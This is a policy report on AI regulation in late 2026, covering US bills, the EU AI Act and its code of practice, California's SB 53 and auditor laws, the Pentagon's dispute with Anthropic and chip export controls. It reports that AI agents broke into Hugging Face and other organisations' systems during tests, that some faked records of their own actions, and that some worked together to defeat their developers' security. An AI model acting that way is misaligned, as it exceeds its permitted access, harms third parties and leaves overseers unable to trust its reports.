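Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and those attorneys general could enforce a federal AI law if Congress lets states do so. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House, where he could vote on whether Congress displaces it.

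The outgoing Republican-controlled Congress sits until 3 January 2027. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September to get the FRONTIER Act a hearing in November and combine it with his other AI bills for a House vote in December. The break with Trahan makes that unlikely for the safety rules. The 11 bills that the Science Committee approved in July could more plausibly pass, since they are less controversial and don't depend on settling what states may do. Limits on chip exports have the best prospects in December, because the leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill. A last attempt to add a ban on state AI laws to that bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to provide them a few weeks before they take over.

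Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers under a new number. It will compete with other AI proposals, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several, including a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists, and a planned bill by Lieu that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

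A floor could probably pass the new House, but it would still need at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature. Trump might well refuse, because he asked for a minimally burdensome national standard and a floor leaves states free to add burdens. A ceiling would suit him better but would lose many of the Democrats whose votes it needs. The most plausible compromise may be a narrow ceiling that takes effect only once the federal rules are working and expires unless Congress renews it. In June, Trahan accepted an expiry date, and Obernolte has already narrowed the ban once.

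State legislatures don't have to wait for any of this. Most meet in January, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect and Fiefia takes his seat in the Utah Senate.

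## Putting an enacted law into effect in the European Union and the US states

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026, while the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. None of these laws specifies everything a developer must do. The EU left the details of its safety duties to a code of practice, California lets each developer write its own safety framework, and Illinois will depend on auditors who have few standards to work from. After a law passes, companies therefore keep bargaining over what it requires with officials, drafting groups and auditors.

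### How the EU arrived at two tiers

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, but had no rules for general-purpose models. That looked like a gap once ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding rules for general-purpose models. It had to agree on the final text with the Council, which represents national governments, and by October the two sides were discussing stricter rules for the most powerful models.

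In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would describe each model in a standard document and would at first face no penalties. Two promising developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, warned that strict rules would hold them back. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was advising Mistral and argued publicly against the rules.

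American companies had started lobbying earlier. OpenAI told Commission officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves, according to documents obtained by Time magazine. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. The count is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show whether the meetings changed the text.

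Under the compromise negotiators reached on 9 December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have heavier duties, such as testing and incident reporting. Developers of free, open models are exempt from the documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic risk.

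The three governments lost their main argument, because the duties are binding and carry fines, but they got part of what they wanted. When negotiators set the threshold for systemic risk, probably only GPT-4 and one or two other models exceeded it, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha started in the lower tier. The law also kept the idea of a code, as a voluntary way to show compliance with the duties. Less than three months later, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it, which was awkward for officials who had defended the company as Europe's alternative to the large American companies.

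### Writing and signing the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asked 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft a code using comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The chairs and vice-chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties took effect.

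The December draft required companies to study the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the March draft moved it to a list of risks they only had to consider. The final code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also requires an outside evaluation of each of these models unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies give their full safety documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

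Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while campaign groups had far less access. The chairs had a fair reason for the workshops, since only the providers knew how their testing worked, but private access to the drafters would also help a company that wanted to weaken the code. The US mission to the EU wrote that month to object to the code. In early July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. The Commission refused, and Mistral announced about a week later that it would sign the code.

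The Commission's first list, in August 2025, had 26 signatories to the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow European AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it objected more to the rules on copyright and transparency than to those on catastrophic risk. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

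A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but it has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions. Signatories got a simpler way to show compliance and a promise of patience in the first year. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the early supervision as very cooperative. His firm represents model providers in Europe, so he saw it from the companies' side.

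### What the Omnibus delayed

Calls for delay succeeded for other parts of the Act. In November 2025, four months after refusing a pause, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the Omnibus, that postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The delay had a practical justification as well as a political one, because European standards bodies were badly late with the technical standards that companies needed to comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

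| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

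Frontier developers therefore got almost no relief as makers of models, though some also sell high-risk systems. The code probably helped protect the frontier rules from delay, because it was hard to argue that companies were still waiting to learn what the rules meant when most of the leading ones had already signed a detailed explanation. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the Act had always provided.

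### The Commission's first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and fine providers under the Act. Fines for a large provider can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) and, in extreme cases, order the provider to withdraw or recall it.

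An order of that kind could cost a developer more than a fine. A developer that earns $20 billion a year, a quarter of it in Europe, would lose as much in sales as the maximum fine of $600 million if the Commission kept its models off the European market for 44 days. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that corrective orders would outnumber large fines in the first year.

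The AI Office sent its first formal requests in the week of 24 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office used one set to ask about security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor models already on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed away from informal talks with it. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties.

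According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, lets the Commission require the documents and also fine a provider for refusing.

The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received the safety questions. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the questions to their agents' break-ins that summer. The AI Office had apparently judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

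Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those break-ins. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. One of the two OpenAI models involved had not been released. The Commission could answer that both companies signed the code, whose safety chapter covers a model's development as well as its sale, but a voluntary promise may not extend the law's reach. It could also investigate whether the released models have the same weaknesses. If the exemption applies, European law has a gap during the months when the most capable models are tested before release.

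The public has little opportunity to press the Commission on this. Help Net Security reports that any individual can use the new complaints tool, but that it excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and insiders can send anonymous reports through a separate whistleblower tool, but a citizen who thinks that OpenAI has broken its safety duties has no dedicated channel.

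The AI Office also needs people who can judge the answers it gets. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research, industrial policy and other parts of the Act. That year the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing models for dangerous abilities. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts now supports the office and that Alessandro Abate of Oxford University has become its lead scientific adviser. The Commission had announced that post in May 2024, so filling it took about two years.

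The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Officials will be able to check a company's claims once these work, but for now they depend mostly on what the company sends them.

### California's first year with SB 53

Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, days before the law took effect. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have also published frameworks, mostly building on safety plans they already had. Publishing the frameworks was the easy part of complying with the law, and the first serious dispute was over how to interpret one of them.

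In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A prosecutor would have to prove that the stricter reading was right, while OpenAI, having written the framework, could explain what it had meant.

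The law's incident rules were harder to apply in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the hack had to be reported in any of the three states. Nobody was injured, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. That category excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, and they thought the hack arguably fell under this exclusion. The required link to catastrophic risk seemed to them the hardest requirement to meet, because the break-in did little damage.

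Their broader objection is that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what that implies about future risk, until someone has investigated, yet reports are meant to let officials start investigating. Their alternative is to require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure. This rule would catch more of the incidents that matter, but it is vaguer, and a cautious company might send officials too many trivial reports. These drawbacks would stay small if the first notice was short and officials could ask for more, which they can't easily do now. The present laws require little beyond a date and a brief summary.

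California's officials read the law narrowly. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He said this 16 days before outside reviewers published their finding that some agents had faked records of their own actions, which is the best evidence that the hack belonged in the deception category. A spokesperson later said that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. That is true, but the law does cover loss of control, and it did not require anyone to report the most serious known case involving an AI system.

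At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". There is no public count of incident reports to check this against. Cal OES is due to produce its first annual summary in January 2027, and it must combine the reports and remove companies' names. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also requires the agency to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

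Cal OES also receives large developers' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The rule, quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, calls for a summary every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. These summaries could have warned the state about uncontrolled agents inside OpenAI, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

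The most visible enforcement so far is California Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He could examine whether OpenAI violated its own framework even if the company had no duty to report the hack.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* connects the request with the summer's break-ins, none of which had triggered the law.

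Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that such rules could form a "moat" around established developers but might still be necessary. OpenAI had already said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays", so it had a commercial reason to want rivals to bear the same costs.

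At first, a new monitoring duty would give OpenAI little protection from competitors. SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for large developers, so most start-ups would be exempt if legislators attached the new duty to the same revenue threshold. The rivals it would cover are Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which can afford to comply. Kimura's argument becomes much stronger if the duties later spread to smaller firms. OpenAI raised this concern in 2025, when it told Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs.

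Newsom went further than OpenAI had asked. His order of 18 September, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cites AI agents that worked together to defeat their developers' security. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four ideas on which he wanted advice:

- placing outside verifiers permanently inside frontier labs
- having verifiers check the safety documents that developers file with the state
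- requiring an emergency shutdown for frontier models
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover cases like the Hugging Face hack

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The experts named in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) had less than eight weeks to work, since agencies owed him recommendations by 16 November. Newsom can't impose any of the four measures on developers without a new law, and he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to pursue them.

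### What New York and Illinois have to set up

New York's new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office that identifies the developer's owners and contacts. Developers' fees help pay the office's running costs, which should protect it from budget cuts better than an ordinary appropriation would, although an agency that depends on fees from a handful of companies might hesitate to offend them. The office can also write rules, so New York can fill in details that California left to developers.

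Illinois won't require auditors until 2028. If a developer's first auditor interprets "substantially complied" leniently, other companies will ask their own auditors to do the same. Illinois officials could counter this by publishing guidance in 2027, before any developer has signed a contract with an auditor.

Information may also fail to reach the officials who need it. Arnold and Llerena criticise some of the state laws for restricting how officials can share what they learn about companies' internal use of models. A report of strange behaviour inside a lab is of little use in an Illinois agency if the federal officials who could act on it never see it.

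California's experience will probably guide both states because it is a year ahead. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and eleven others, argues that California's early choices will shape its approach for years, including how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. The list of contributors also illustrates how few people have the expertise. Since finishing their work on it, one writer has joined Cal OES and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's working group, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the report, has gone to OpenAI. Regulators are recruiting from the same small pool as the companies they regulate, which can pay far more, though none of this proves regulatory capture.

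### California's rules for auditors

Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance supplied much of the case for outside verifiers. It argued that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, and that the government should instead license several private bodies, which would compete on cost and methods. Developers that chose to submit to one of these bodies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

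California's SB 813 began as a version of this bargain. In April 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. By mid-2026 a different design had replaced the immunity. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes audits against an "advanced safety standard" and a state commission on AI standards.

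On 24 August legislators removed the commission and the state standards and made clear that no company had to hire a verifier. The Business Software Alliance welcomed these amendments but still opposed the bill as premature. OpenAI supported the bill and its companion, AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom signed both on 9 September. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework".

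AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who can show the state that they know how to assess AI risks. Newsom's order brought the preparations forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the verifiers' criteria and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the register.

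Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the independence rules. Auditors may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years and describe each audit's limitations. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

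California has strict rules for auditors but no frontier law that requires an audit. SB 813 also gives developers little reason to volunteer for one, because it lost its immunity clause. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, a phrase whose meaning is unclear, according to Mondaq. The auditors' first customers may come from Illinois, where audits start a month after California's register should open.

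### When the audited company pays

California's rules forbid many conflicts of interest but allow the most obvious one, since the developer chooses and pays its verifier. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, for a total of $10 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the verifier $3 million on average. A lenient report could get the verifier removed from the register, which would destroy a business worth, say, $40 million. Leniency is still more profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 7.5%. If the state never repeats the tests, that chance is close to zero.

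A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that this matters. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on the trial, which covered 473 plants, and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

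Frontier AI differs from factory pollution in some ways that could make audits more reliable and others that could make them less so. Auditors have a reputation to protect, and a developer with a famous product may want a report that sceptics will believe. But there are only about half a dozen large clients, so losing one could ruin a small auditor. The measurement is also much harder to repeat than one of chimney soot, which has a correct value, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

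The review of the Hugging Face hack shows the value and the weakness of private investigators. METR and Redwood Research published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and the state had produced nothing comparable. But OpenAI decided what they could examine. Mission Local reports that the company limited the review to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A law can fix that by letting the auditor set the scope instead of the client.

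The Gujarat reforms would be fairly cheap to copy. Illinois or California could collect a fee from each large developer, as New York will for its office, and use the money to assign auditors and repeat a sample of their tests. Funding could still be an obstacle. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version of AB 1405 capped auditors' fees at the reasonable cost of administering the bill. That might pay for a register, but probably not for repeating tests on frontier models. Developers would also object to letting an auditor chosen by the state examine their most valuable secrets. That objection is reasonable, but banks and drug companies have long had to admit government inspectors they did not choose.

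### How failure shows

A lack of fines may mean that everybody obeys a law or that nobody enforces it. Better evidence of which is true comes from routine matters, most of which have specific dates.

| Sign | What has happened already | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines | The EU's code came out ten weeks late | California's verifier criteria, due 1 May 2027 |
| Unfilled posts | The AI Office took about two years to fill its top scientific post | New York's new office, from January 2027 |
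| Frameworks rewritten around a release | OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over what a framework required | The justification a company must publish with each material change |
| No published findings | The Commission did not name the firms that got its safety questions | California's first incident summary, due January 2027 |

A missed deadline can be harmless, as when the code's drafters used an extra ten weeks to finish a text that most leading developers signed. A delay is more worrying when officials miss a date on which other duties depend, as happened with the technical standards for high-risk systems, because companies then have a strong argument for postponing those duties too.

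Changes to companies' safety frameworks need closer reading. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine leading AI companies twice a year, warned in 2026 that many frontier developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments, according to KQED. Some changes are sensible, since a test that was useful in 2025 may no longer be useful. To judge a change, one can compare its date with that of the next release and check whether the new model would have passed under the old text.

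California's January summary will be the first published count of incidents under any of the state laws. Agents from three large developers broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, so if the summary lists no incidents for that year, either the definition is too narrow or companies aren't reporting. Cal OES could find out which by comparing its files with what the companies have since made public.

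## Weighing national security claims

Opponents of frontier AI laws often argue that safety duties weaken national security, while supporters of stricter laws argue that national security requires them. Both sides can be sincere, because people use "national security" for at least three claims, and each supports a different kind of rule.

| Claim | Who has made it | Rule it supports |
|---|---|---|
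| Rules would cost America its lead over China | President Trump; Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2025 | Few duties on developers |
| Dangerous models need government control | Ro Khanna; the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act | Testing before release, and a power to suspend a model |
| The state must be free to use the models it buys | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Contracts that allow "all lawful uses" |

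These claims can conflict. A government that holds back dangerous models may slow its own progress in the race, and so may one that shuts a leading developer out of its military. The race claim can also be used to argue for stricter rules. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying on 3 December that losing the race was "not an option". Scott was arguing for tighter control of chip sales. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted those controls and also wanted to rein in AI development at home.

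### The race with China

People who use the race claim against safety laws argue that the duties add expense or delay for American developers, that Chinese developers don't face the same burdens, and that China therefore catches up. The strength of this argument depends on how large the expense and delay are compared with the American lead.

Public evidence on the costs is thin. California's law has applied for less than a year, and the industry's best-known estimate, a trade group's $600 billion, covered AI laws of every kind. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays", but it was describing safeguards it adopted after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. Even a cost of $20 million a year would be at most 0.6% of AI spending for any company big enough to face the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties.

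Lost time could matter more than money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A 30-day review, the longest that Trump's June order provides for, would use up about a seventh of the average lead if the company stopped all other work for the month. But developers can train their next model while officials test the last one, and the three state laws impose no waiting period. Epoch AI's estimate also compares only published models, so it misses whatever each side keeps private.

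Delaying a model's release can hurt the company that made it without hurting the country. If officials held back an OpenAI model for a month and customers went to Google, OpenAI would lose sales, but the United States would lose little or no ground to China. Executives who warn about the race with China rarely distinguish between the company's losses and the country's.

Supporters of safety rules reply that a security failure can also erase a lead, and faster than any review. Suppose America is seven months ahead and theft of its best model's weights would erase the whole lead. A security rule that delayed the model by a week would still be worth having if it cut the chance of theft by more than about 3.3 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible, because when Wang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 commitments, the average for protecting weights was only 17%.

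The calculation overstates the case for the reply, because a thief gets one model but not the skill or chips to build its successor. It also supports only some safety rules. Requiring companies to protect model weights, as the EU does for providers of the riskiest models, could preserve a lead, but requiring them to publish a summary of a risk assessment probably has little effect on the race.

### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

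The claim that the state must be free to use what it buys led to a lawsuit in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

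Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth answered that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. His negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time for an exception. If that account is right, the Pentagon had a reasonable worry, since an officer can hardly wait for a supplier's permission during an operation.

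On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to military systems and the second as essential to them. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

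| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 2026 | Designation lawful, by 2 to 1, September 2026 |

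In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the first statute covers secret sabotage, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

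The Washington judges reached the opposite result partly because their statute is worded more broadly, as PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

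The courts also described the technology differently. Lin found that the disputed limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the Pentagon. Katsas relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. According to PJ Media, the record before his court also described Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

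Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*), so people with long careers in security disagree about which side protects national security. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out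 of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not ban Claude from other agencies.

### Procurement as a substitute for legislation

Congress has written little law on autonomous weapons or on AI surveillance of Americans, so Michael and Amodei bargained over both by email. If Congress banned some of these uses, "all lawful uses" would exclude them, and a supplier would have less need for its own restrictions. The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military fights. That is also a good reason to pass a statute, which Congress would have to debate in public.

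A contract binds only the company that signs it, and the next defense secretary can change the terms. Contracting also gives officials a way to punish a supplier for its opinions, which was Lin's main finding. The D.C. Circuit's decision could discourage safety measures. If built-in restrictions count as manipulation, a developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, as its published safety framework promises, might put its defense sales at risk. Later courts may not go that far, because the majority was concerned with tasks that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. Anthropic told the full court that the ruling presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

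Procurement rules work better when Congress writes them, because suppliers can read the terms before they bid and the same terms apply to their competitors. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026 required the Pentagon to create security standards for the AI it acquires, including protection for model weights, and to make contractors follow them. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI* (2026) suggests that these standards could become the norm well beyond defence because the Pentagon buys so much. According to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025), the law also ordered a framework for testing and approving models, due by June 2027. These requirements do not bind a frontier developer that has no Pentagon business.

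### Licences for 880,000 chips

The government already has a kind of control over advanced chips that it lacks over models. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The conditions included an outside review and limits linked to sales in the United States, and Trump wanted a 25% fee for the government (Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026)).

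A New York Times investigation published on 7 November 2026 found that the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers, Lau and colleagues report. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records. They showed that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. By May neither chipmaker had delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

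If each chip is about as fast as an H100, the 880,000 approved chips could together perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold for a frontier model, in a little over three days. Tencent's share would take about 19 days. No single company would have had all the chips, but the approvals were clearly large enough to affect the race that the administration cites in arguing against safety laws.

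There is a serious case for allowing AI chip exports. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former member of Congress recalls voting in 1998 to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American export rules. Congress relaxed the policy about 14 years later. He fears the same result for chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

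Huawei's growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because Beijing's preference for Chinese suppliers could also explain it, and chip counts don't measure how fast each chip is. The satellite comparison is useful mainly as a warning that controls work badly when buyers can easily find or make a substitute. That gives supporters of chip controls a reason to restrict chipmaking equipment too.

Chinese developers could also avoid importing restricted chips by renting time on them in data centres abroad. An interim Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that an operator may also need a licence before it starts using chips it already owns for such customers. The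 House has passed a separate bill that would close the gap more directly by letting Commerce license remote access itself.

### What Congress put in the defence bill

Members of both parties proposed to go further. In November they circulated language from four bills to include in the annual defence authorisation. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said House and Senate leaders had cleared three of them by 3 December, when Tim Scott gave the last approval needed.

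| Bill | What it would do | Late changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation above the H200 | New limits on Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Require a location-tracking or inventory system for advanced chips sent abroad | None reported |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then extend American controls to foreign firms | Foreign firms may service restricted machines with American permission, where an earlier text banned it |

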